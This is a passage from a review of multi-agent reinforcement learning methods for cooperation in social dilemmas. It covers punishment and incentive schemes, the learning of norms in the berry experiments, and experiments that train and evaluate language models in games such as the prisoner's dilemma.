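In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to punish without rewarding the punisher. Their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), first trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt the agent most. The network gives each possible action a probability, and APC treats an action as defection if its probability is above the average, which is 0.2 when there are five possible actions.

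A fixed formula then sets the fine in proportion to the action's probability. If the most harmful action has probability 0.5 and the co-player chose an action whose probability is 0.3, the fine is 60 per cent of the maximum. The chance that the agent imposes the fine depends on how often defection has fallen recently. If it fell in six of the last ten periods, the agent fines a defector 60 per cent of the time.

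Tang and colleagues proved that APC agents converge to cooperation in the public goods game. In the example above, a player who contributes loses 0.4 units on balance, and a free rider faces fines from four others, so each fine has to exceed only 0.1. In simulations, a maximum fine of 0.3 was enough for full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A maximum fine of 0.2 was enough only when the punishment cost was at most 0.4. The proof assumes that the other agents will punish. APC agents learn to recognise harm and avoid fines, but they never decide whether punishing is worth its cost. The designer settles that in advance with a formula, which avoids the second-order problem without solving it.

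The researchers also tested APC in four simulated worlds: Coin Game, a snow-clearing game, a stag hunt and a foraging game with twelve agents. They chose the maximum fine in each to offset the gain from defecting, and punishing cost as much as the fine took away. The table shows the group's total reward from the game, before fines and their costs:

| Version | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
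|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Untrained harm predictor | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Always fines defectors | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

Most of the benefit came from learning which actions were harmful. Adapting the chance of a fine made almost no difference among agents that all used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It did matter against a scripted player that always defected, because an agent using the full method gradually stopped wasting money on fines.

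Tang and colleagues compared APC with two older methods that give punishers an extra reward. In Coin Game, agents trained with one of the older methods learned to punish every action and never learned to collect coins. Dasgupta and Musolesi had avoided this problem by compensating agents only when they punished defectors.

### When the payoffs change

Another weakness of fixed-size incentives is that they can become too small when payoffs grow. Multiplying every payoff in the IPD by ten leaves the dilemma unchanged but makes the payment needed to secure cooperation ten times as large. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, proposed DRIVE, a method that bases incentives on the difference between agents' rewards.

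When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, while each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward. Suppose one player has been exploiting another in the standard IPD. It reports 5, the exploited player's average is 0, and the difference is −5. The defector's reward becomes 0 and the cooperator's becomes 5. Since the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay at 3 and 1, cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the differences are too, so cooperation remains the better choice.

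Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO and other incentive methods in the IPD, in Coin Game with two and four agents, and in Harvest, where twelve agents share apples that stop growing back if they are all picked. Each method had 20 runs. With constant rewards, agents using DRIVE cooperated about as well as those using the best alternative, which has fixed payments. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways, such as a steady rise to five times the original level. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when rewards fell almost to zero. The fixed-payment method deteriorated in nearly every case. LIO still performed well in the four-player Coin Game but did much worse elsewhere, even though it learns its payments, probably in part because they have a fixed maximum. In the IPD that maximum was 3 points, while a fivefold rise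 in rewards pushes the payment needed for cooperation above 5.

DRIVE agents learn their policies and what rewards to expect, but the designer supplies the whole system of transfers. The system also depends on agents reporting honestly. A defector that doesn't report its reward keeps the full 5 points, and a neighbour that sends back a false difference can penalise an innocent agent.

### Retaliating through the game itself

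Two other methods need neither payments nor fines. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents called Reciprocators, which keep a running account with each co-player. After every move, a Reciprocator estimates how much the co-player's action changed its own expected reward, compared with what the co-player usually does. It adds this to the account and subtracts the effect of its own action on the co-player. It then receives an extra reward:

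extra reward = balance before the move × effect of its own action on the co-player

If the balance is +2, helping the co-player by 1.5 points earns the Reciprocator an extra 3 points and reduces the balance by 1.5. If the balance is −2, hurting the co-player by 1.5 points earns the same bonus. The Reciprocator is therefore rewarded for repaying both favours and injuries, and the co-player learns that helpful actions lead to better results. The designer builds in this incentive, but the agent has to learn how the players' actions affect each other's rewards and how to act on those estimates. To make them, it must be able to see the co-player's rewards.

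Zhou and colleagues have the Reciprocator update its estimate of the co-player's usual behaviour slowly, using several past episodes. Otherwise a co-player could defect until defection counted as normal, and the Reciprocator would stop punishing it. They report that Reciprocators led naive learners to cooperate in the IPD and Coin Game and resisted exploitation by more sophisticated shaping agents.

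Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, went further and let agents see only their own rewards. Their agent learns a Q-function, which estimates the value of each combination of the two players' actions, and a model that predicts how the co-player will respond. To estimate how an action affects the co-player, the agent swaps the roles and estimates how well it would do in the co-player's position. Adding this estimate to its own value gives the agent a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one.

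In this version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the usual 5. Suppose the agent weights its own payoff and its co-player's equally. If it expects its co-player to cooperate, cooperating gives a total of 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting gives 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects defection, cooperating gives 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting gives 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore always cooperates, which makes it easy to exploit. Against a learner trained with PPO, it earned 0.7 points per round while the learner earned 3.7.

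Morri and colleagues therefore added a retaliation rule. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. It keeps a running total of how much worse the co-player's moves are for it than a cooperative partner's would be. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the cooperative one. The agent learns both policies, but the designer sets the threshold and the length of the punishment.

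The researchers tested this agent with PPO learners in three repeated games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. The table gives the two players' combined reward:

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pre-trained agent | PPO with an agent still learning |
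|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The pre-trained agent's policies stayed fixed while the PPO learner trained against it, so this was also a modest test of whether the agent could be exploited. In the IPD, the best strategy the learner found was to cooperate.

Retaliation helped less in CleanUp-Lite, the small river-and-orchard game used to test COALA-PG. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14 ± 5. A PPO learner paired with the always-cooperative agent earned a total of 18 ± 5, and one paired with the retaliating agent earned 16 ± 2. The retaliating agent tried to zap its co-player about twice as often as the cooperative one did, and the PPO learner cleaned somewhat more, but an agent that has just been zapped can't clean. The method also covers only two-player games, in which it is always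 clear who defected.

### Whose reward do they pursue?

Several of these methods change what an agent tries to maximise. A Reciprocator is rewarded for returning favours, a DRIVE agent loses what it gained by exploiting a neighbour, and Morri and colleagues' cooperative policy counts the value of its co-player's position as well as its own. One can object that such agents cooperate because their designers made them less selfish, so they don't show how self-interested agents could learn to cooperate.

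The objection is weakest against LIO, whose incentive function learns only from the giver's own reward in the game. The agents also use it selfishly. A LIO agent defected while rewarding a naive learner for cooperating, and in the one-sided Escape Room the recipient ended up slightly worse off than if it had never moved. The giver had offered more than the penalty for pulling the lever until the recipient formed the habit, and could then offer less. Yang and colleagues consider preventing such exploitation an open problem. But LIO agents are not purely self-interested, at least in the IPD, where they ignored the reward they lost by giving incentives.

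We can test the other methods by asking whether a selfish owner would want their agent to use them. Against a PPO learner in the IPD, Morri and colleagues' retaliating agent earns about 3 points per round, while another PPO learner in its place would earn 1. An owner who cared only about the original reward would therefore choose the retaliating agent, even if the agent maximises something else. DRIVE fails this test because an owner could earn more by programming their agent to exploit others and never report its rewards.

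In larger groups, the answer depends on who else is willing to punish. Suppose that five APC agents play the public goods game with fines of 0.7, and one owner switches off its agent's ability to punish. If one of the other four agents free rides, the remaining three still fine it a total of 2.1 units, far more than the 0.4 it saves by not contributing. Cooperation continues, and the owner who opted out no longer shares the cost of enforcing it. This saves the owner something only when there is someone to fine, such as a newcomer who is still learning the rules.

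## Learning to enforce a group's rules: the berry experiments

Besides punishing people who refuse to cooperate, human groups enforce taboos on foods, clothes and words, often without knowing what a taboo is for. Some taboos have no practical use. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how learning agents come to enforce such rules. They found that a pointless rule can help a group learn a useful one, a result they first reported in a 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.

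### A poisonous berry and a taboo

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, look for berries in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. Each has its own neural network, sees its surroundings as coloured pixels and learns only from its own reward. A berry is worth 4 points. Berries grow back quickly, so the agents hardly compete for food. They come in 24 colours, and the pink ones are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a pink berry, the value of each further berry it eats drops to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has great difficulty learning which one poisoned it.

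Any agent can fire a beam at another nearby, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour. The other agents can see this mark, but the agent itself can't. Hitting a marked agent earns the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and removes the mark. The group still loses 20 points in total.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

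- **No rules:** no berry is taboo, so punishing never pays.
- **One taboo:** the poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Two taboos:** the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are taboo.

These payoffs make both punishing and obeying hard to learn at first. An agent gains 15 points by hitting a marked target and loses 20 by hitting an unmarked one, so firing is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is marked exceeds 20/35, or 57 per cent. An agent that can't yet recognise the mark should not fire at all. Eating a harmless taboo berry earns 4 points but risks losing 35, so unless another berry is just as close, it is worthwhile until the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or 11 per cent. A taboo therefore has little effect until the group enforces it fairly reliably.

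### Enforcement before compliance

Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. Agents in groups with one or two taboos soon spent less time poisoned than those without. After the early stage of learning, groups with taboos also earned more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

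Agents learned the necessary skills in a fixed order. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, since those shots only lost them points. They then became better at catching marked agents, so punishments rose. After that they began to avoid taboo berries, and punishments became rarer because there were fewer offenders.

Groups with two taboos at first broke them more often than groups with one, because twice as many berries were forbidden, and so they also punished more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one taboo and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues split training into ten periods and compared the total rewards of 15 groups in each condition. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth (p = 0.022) could be due to chance, given the ten comparisons. The extra taboo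 sped up learning but brought no clear advantage by the end of training.

The researchers' explanation is that learning to enforce one taboo helps an agent enforce another, because a marked agent looks the same whichever taboo it broke, and chasing and hitting it takes the same skill. Every agent that eats the harmless taboo berry therefore gives the others practice in punishing. Learning to avoid one colour doesn't teach an agent to avoid another, but better enforcers punish pink-berry eaters sooner and more reliably. That punishment is much easier to learn from than a poison that acts 100 steps later.

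Differences between groups support this explanation. Among groups with one taboo, those that punished most in the first fifth of training spent the least time poisoned in the next fifth (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker with two taboos and could be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), but those groups all punished a lot early on, which left less variation to measure.

Köster and colleagues also took agents out of their groups at 20 points in training and placed each in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry. Their behaviour in the group was therefore not just a reaction to whoever was around them.

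If practice is what matters, other ways of giving agents more offenders to punish early in training should work too. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't show that human societies have pointless rules for this reason.

### Letting the group choose the rule

In the berry experiments, the designer decided which berries were taboo. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that have to settle on a rule themselves.

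In one of the two games, sixteen agents share 384 berry patches, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Each patch produces berries at a rate proportional to the number of patches of the same colour, so a colour's total output grows with the square of its number of patches. A field of one colour yields 384² = 147,456 units, while an even mixture of the three yields 3 × 128² = 49,152, a third as much. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other half prefer green in the same way, and none prefer blue.

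The group would do best to agree on one colour, but two problems make this difficult. At first, an agent that plants red gains little unless others do too, and some of them may be planting green. Vinitsky and colleagues call this the start-up problem. Later, when one colour dominates, each agent gains more by eating than by planting, which is the free-rider problem.

An agent's colour is a visible record of what it has done. It takes the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so grey agents are usually free riders. Agents can also zap each other. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is out of play for a while. No colour is forbidden, and agents have selfish reasons to zap, such as getting to a berry first.

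The new element is a classifier, a network that sorts situations into two types. Every agent receives a public record of each time one agent had another within zapping range, including what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Each agent trains its own classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish in a given situation. The agent then gains 0.2 points for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment and loses 0.4 points for zapping when it doesn't.

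This can turn a slight tendency into a rule, because the researchers give punished and unpunished cases equal total weight when training the classifier. Suppose grey and coloured agents are equally common, and agents initially happen to zap grey ones 6 per cent of the time and coloured ones 3 per cent. Grey agents then make up two thirds of the punished cases but only 49 per cent of the unpunished ones. The classifier gives grey agents a score of 0.67/(0.67 + 0.49), or 58 per cent, and coloured agents a score of 40 per cent. Since the cut-off is 50 per cent, agents now earn a bonus for zapping grey agents, the free riders, and are penalised for zapping coloured ones, the planters. This strengthens the original pattern, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

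In 20 runs of this game, agents with the classifier planted an average of more than half the patches in a single colour and earned more than ordinary learners. They also did better in ten runs of a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where agents must agree on which kind to clean. They did not zap less than ordinary learners in either game, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped. In the berry game, planting the dominant colour became safer than free riding or planting the next most common colour.

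The bandwagon solves the start-up problem by making agents agree on a color, but that color need not be a good one, and some groups settled on blue. If all agents eat equal shares, an average berry is worth 1.5 points in a red or green field, 1 in a blue field and 1.33 in an even mixture. A blue field grows three times as many berries as the mixture, so it produces 2.25 times as many points, but only two thirds as many as a red or green field. Changing from blue to red would benefit half the agents and harm none, yet an agent that starts planting red risks punishment.

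These rules also stay stable partly because the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a set number of steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in Clean Up, the group's reward rose early and then quickly fell, possibly because once agents stop doing something, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifiers stop predicting that the group would punish it. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but by a smaller margin than agents that learned from the full public record.

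### Learning rules without punishment

A sanction is both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to obey it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) studied these two roles separately in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents have a built-in motive to obey any rule they believe exists, so they only have to learn what the rules are, which they do without sanctions.

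Each agent assumes that the others share some set of rules and otherwise pursue their own interests. If they repeatedly pass up something they should want, a rule is a likely explanation. Suppose agents would take an apple from a neighbour's land 80 per cent of the time if this were allowed and 10 per cent of the time if it were forbidden. A newcomer starts by giving the rule a probability of 5 per cent, as in the paper. Each time someone leaves such an apple alone, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After four such observations the probability is 96 per cent, just above the 95 per cent at which the newcomer starts to obey. A single theft would then lower it to 73 per cent.

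In the main experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents in a world with orchards, private land and a river that needed cleaning. The experienced agents followed five rules, and the newcomer considered 68 possible rules. After 300 steps, it had adopted 83 per cent of the group's rules on average. Agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps, but Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer started with much more: a list of possible rules, a model of its world and a full view of everyone's actions.

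The newcomer also adopted too many rules, and only 32 per cent of them were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones. Others fitted the group's behaviour by accident, such as a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, a level it seldom reached because the cleaners did their work. The newcomer was also slow to accept a real rule that farmers must pay cleaners. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which looked like evidence that the rule did not exist.

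Oldenburg and Tan tested whether rules outlast the agents that follow them by replacing each agent with a novice when its lifespan ended. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived for 600. Each duty applied to a single role, so a novice often had only one agent to learn it from. Every ten steps, the agents also chose again which uncertain rules to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

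Groups with only novices also developed shared rules. Each agent tried out possible rules at random, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rules were real. In about six in ten runs, the agents agreed that one role should clean the river when it became dirty. In nearly half, they agreed not to move while facing east. Unlike the taboo on the harmless berry, the rule about facing east gave no one practice in punishing, so it only hindered the agents.

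### Language models as newcomers

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn an unfamiliar rule by joining a community. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where scripted agents follow one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should have. A red cross briefly marks anyone who breaks the rule. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and then has to complete two tasks in new episodes without breaking it.

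| Newcomer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best agent trained by reinforcement learning alone | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

The human score covers 25 of the rules and uses the best human performance on each, so an average person would score lower. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that finding the rule is harder than following it.

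The models improved their beliefs about the rule mostly after breaking it themselves. They learned less from seeing others punished and hardly anything from seeing others obey, which was the evidence Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer relied on. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol continued to believe that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this without being punished. Fine-tuning a small model on related exercises raised its success on new rules from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but didn't make it learn more from others' behaviour. Newer models may do better. The newcomers also never had to punish anyone, so the test didn't measure whether skill at enforcing one rule carries over to another.

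### Where the rule and the motive come from

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reserves the term "emergent" for norms that arise through repeated interaction, without central design or enforcement. The three sets of experiments meet this standard to different degrees:

| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | Oldenburg and Tan's novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content of the rule** | Chosen by the designer | Settled by the group | Settled by the group, from a list of 68 |
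| **Recognising violations** | Mark supplied by the designer | Learned from public sanctions | Supplied with each rule |
| **Motive to punish** | 15 points per offender | Bonus for punishing as the group does | No punishment |
| **Motive to obey** | Learned from being punished | Learned from being punished | Built in |

Köster and colleagues state that they supplied both the taboos in the berry experiments and a "hefty" reward for enforcing them. Their experiments therefore show how agents learn to enforce a rule, but not where the rule comes from. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, the agents develop the content of the rule themselves, but the researchers still supply the motive to enforce it, in the form of a bonus. This bonus solves the second-order free-rider problem in advance, much as compensation for punishers did in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments.

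Whether the novices' rules count as norms depends on the definition. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls behaviour normative only if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it. Under that definition, a habit that spreads without sanctions, like not moving while facing east, would be only a convention.

Competition between rules could explain why some spread and others don't. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses how a norm can take over a population when agents compare norms and adopt those that serve them better. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents don't compare norms, so a group can get stuck with blue berries.

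The motive to punish is harder to explain. Köster and colleagues expect that if agents who ignored an offence were also marked, others would learn to punish them. But the game's designer would still have to supply the new mark and the reward for acting on it. Punishing those who ignore an offence is a metanorm, a rule about enforcing rules, which *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) traces back to Axelrod. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* treats the wide variation in metanorms between human societies as evidence that people learn them.

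Language models may already have a motive to punish before a simulation begins. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), language-model agents often punished unfairness even in private, where it could not improve their reputation. They presumably learned this from human writing, in which case their motive also came from outside the simulation.

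## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Most of the agents described so far began training with random weights. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including a lot about fairness, promises, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma itself. This could make cooperation easier to reach, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a cooperative model is reciprocating or would cooperate whatever the other player did.

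### How models behave without such training

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player can invest money with another, who can share or keep the returns. They gave the actions neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points. In one-off games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about a fifth of cases in the public goods game.

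The researchers then changed the games in four ways that should let selfish players cooperate:

- **Repetition:** a model meets the same co-player again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and sees the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** a model meets a new co-player each round and sees that co-player's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees how the co-player's earlier partners had behaved with others.
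- **Mediation:** players can hand over their move to a mediator, which follows a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average score after simulated selection, in which models that score well become more common.

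| Setting | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium in every row except the first, so the differences come from how the models play. Repetition worked well in the two games with only two players and two actions, recovering 77 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 89 per cent in the trust game. It recovered only 36 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma and 33 per cent in the public goods game. Reputation worked badly partly because the models hardly rewarded good behaviour. They cooperated less with a co-player that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no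 record.

Selection made repeated play more effective at supporting cooperation because it removed the models that undermined cooperation among the others. In one-off games, selection reduced cooperation because cooperative models such as GPT-4o scored worst and were eliminated.

### Longer histories

A reciprocating agent has to remember what its co-player did, but a longer record can reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models, each playing copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, and showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds. When the models reasoned before each move, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

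In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of remembering more rounds depended heavily on the model. When GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning, it cooperated 99 per cent of the time with one remembered round and 25 per cent with eighty. The other six models still cooperated 100 per cent of the time with eighty.

Those perfect scores are poor evidence of reciprocity. Five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9 per cent of the time even when they gave no reasoning and saw no history, so they couldn't have been responding to their co-player's moves. These models may simply favour the cooperative option, and a defector could exploit that.

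Reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the trust game with eighty remembered rounds, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defection and the retaliation it triggers both stay in the record for many rounds, which gives a model that reasons about the record more reasons to retaliate again.

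To test whether the record's content mattered, and not just its length, the researchers replaced all but the last two of the eighty rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The prompt was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With a memory of eighty rounds, its cooperation rose from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, although it hadn't trained on either game. But 98 per cent of the examples ended with a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever its co-player does. Games between copies of the model can't rule this out.

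### Three games for training

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to such habits when models train on their own reward in a social dilemma. They used three games, each lasting ten rounds in training.

The first is the IPD with the standard payoffs, but the prompt never mentions prisoners or cooperation and labels the moves A and B, so a model can't rely so easily on what it has read about the game.

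In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players can see both sets of values. The players always value at least one kind of item differently, but the whole collection is worth the same to both. Each player states how many of each item it wants to keep. If their claims to one kind of item total more than ten, the players share the ten in proportion to their claims.

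Suppose hats are worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and both value balls equally. Leaving out the balls, the payoffs are:

| | Bob claims only books | Bob claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice claims only hats** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **Alice claims everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

A player always gains 5 points by claiming everything, but this makes the other player lose 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one, because cooperating gives the recipient ten times as many points as the giver gives up.

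Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Two players divide ten coins after each secretly receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Neither knows who has won, so each sends one message before they claim coins simultaneously. They see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so they can respond to lies as well as greedy claims.

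The pair does best when both players report their hands truthfully and give all the coins to the winner. Each player then averages 50 points per round, because each wins half the time. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5. A greedy player paired with an honest cooperator averages 52.5 and leaves the cooperator with 25. If the greedy player can also persuade the cooperator every round that it has the winning hand, it averages 55 and the cooperator gets nothing.

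### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues first used a multi-agent version of GRPO, the algorithm that Meulemans had suggested for training language models to cooperate. The algorithm runs several games with the same random draws of values or hands. For each round, it compares the reward that followed in one game with the average in the others, and makes the model's choice more likely if that reward was higher. One model played both sides. The researchers trained only a set of added weights, about 0.1 per cent of the total.

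All the models tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the IPD, every model began with more than the reward for mutual defection and lost this advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands truthfully but still claimed all the coins.

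The cooperative habits that models bring from human writing therefore don't survive naive learning, even in games where greed gains very little.

One remedy is to train both players on the sum of their rewards. Models trained this way learned to cooperate fully in Trust-and-Split, but greedy agents exploited them easily because the shared reward had given the models no reason to defend themselves.

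### Advantage Alignment

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which some of them had developed for smaller networks. Like the related earlier method LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness), Advantage Alignment is designed to influence how a co-player values its actions. It does this by changing only the weight that an ordinary policy gradient gives to each action.

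Write A¹ₜ for the advantage to agent 1 of what happens in round t (how much better things turn out than it expected), and A²ₜ for the advantage to agent 2. The new weight follows from an assumption about how agent 2 behaves:

1. Agent 2 chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward it expects after that action. The number β sets how strongly it responds to differences in value.
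2. In an earlier round k, agent 2's action led to an advantage of A¹ₖ for agent 1. Agent 1 would like agent 2 to choose that action more often if A¹ₖ is positive and less often if it is negative.
3. To make the action more common, agent 1 has to raise its Q, which includes everything agent 2 receives later. A move in round t that brings agent 2 an advantage of A²ₜ adds γᵗ⁻ᵏA²ₜ to the value of what agent 2 did in round k.
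4. The benefit of this influence to agent 1 is therefore proportional to βγᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖA²ₜ.

Adding up the benefit over all earlier rounds, with one more constant factor of γ, gives the weight for agent 1's action in round t:

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

An ordinary policy gradient uses only A¹ₜ. The added term is positive when agent 1 helps a co-player after doing well itself, or hurts a co-player after doing badly.

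For an example, take the standard IPD between players who have so far cooperated at random half the time, and count only immediate payoffs. Each player expects 2.25 points per round. If an agent cooperates, it averages 1.5 points and its co-player 4, so its own advantage is −0.75 and its co-player's is +1.75. If it defects, the advantages are +0.75 and −1.75. In the same way, the co-player's move in the previous round brought the agent an advantage of +1.75 if it cooperated and −1.75 if it defected. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and looking back only one round, the size of the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.75 × 1.75, or 1.24:

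| Co-player's last move | Agent's move now | Own advantage | Added term | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | −0.75 | +1.24 | +0.49 |
| Cooperated | Defect | +0.75 | −1.24 | −0.49 |
| Defected | Cooperate | −0.75 | −1.24 | −1.99 |
| Defected | Defect | +0.75 | +1.24 | +1.99 |

The agent's own advantage always favours defection. With the added term, training makes the agent more likely to return favours and punish defections, which is tit-for-tat.

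In the example, returning a favour gets a positive weight only if β is above about 0.3. The right value of β depends on the size of the payoffs, because the added term multiplies two advantages. If all payoffs are ten times as large, the added term grows a hundredfold, while the agent's own advantage grows only tenfold.

The added term closely resembles the bonus given to Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators, which is a running balance multiplied by the effect of the agent's move on its co-player. Zhou and colleagues built in that bonus as a motive, whereas this term comes from an argument about the agent's own future reward. The argument depends on the assumption that co-players respond to the long-run value of their actions. Calculating the term also requires the co-player's rewards during training, which are available when a model plays itself.

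In half the games, the researchers replaced the current co-player with a stored earlier version of the model to keep training from getting stuck with two defectors. Using stored versions made no noticeable difference to ordinary GRPO, so it can't fully explain why the two methods had such different results.

### What the trained models learned

Piche and colleagues trained eight models in each game with different random seeds. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the models learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with themselves and with an unconditional cooperator, and lost only the first round to an unconditional defector. A purely selfish agent would have exploited the unconditional cooperator, but the models had trained only with themselves and their earlier versions, so they had little chance to learn to do so.

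In Split No-Comm, the models earned about 86 per cent of the full cooperative payoff when playing themselves. Two players who always claim everything earn about 65 per cent on average, once the balls are included, so the models achieved roughly three fifths of the possible improvement. Their strategy was less forgiving than in the IPD and closer to grim trigger, since a single greedy claim could make a model claim everything for the rest of the game. This strategy protects against exploitation, but one misunderstanding can permanently end cooperation.

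In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight models learned the plan that maximises the pair's total, claiming nearly all the coins with a winning hand and nearly none with a losing one. In one game, a co-player claimed ten coins with a losing hand, and the model did the same in the next round. After the co-player gave up its coins again, the model went back to cooperating.

The researchers also tested the models with partners trained separately by GRPO. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with agents that had learned to maximise the joint reward, and almost always defected against greedy agents. These partners provide a better test than copies of the model, although they were trained on the same game by a similar process.

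### Training new agents to exploit them

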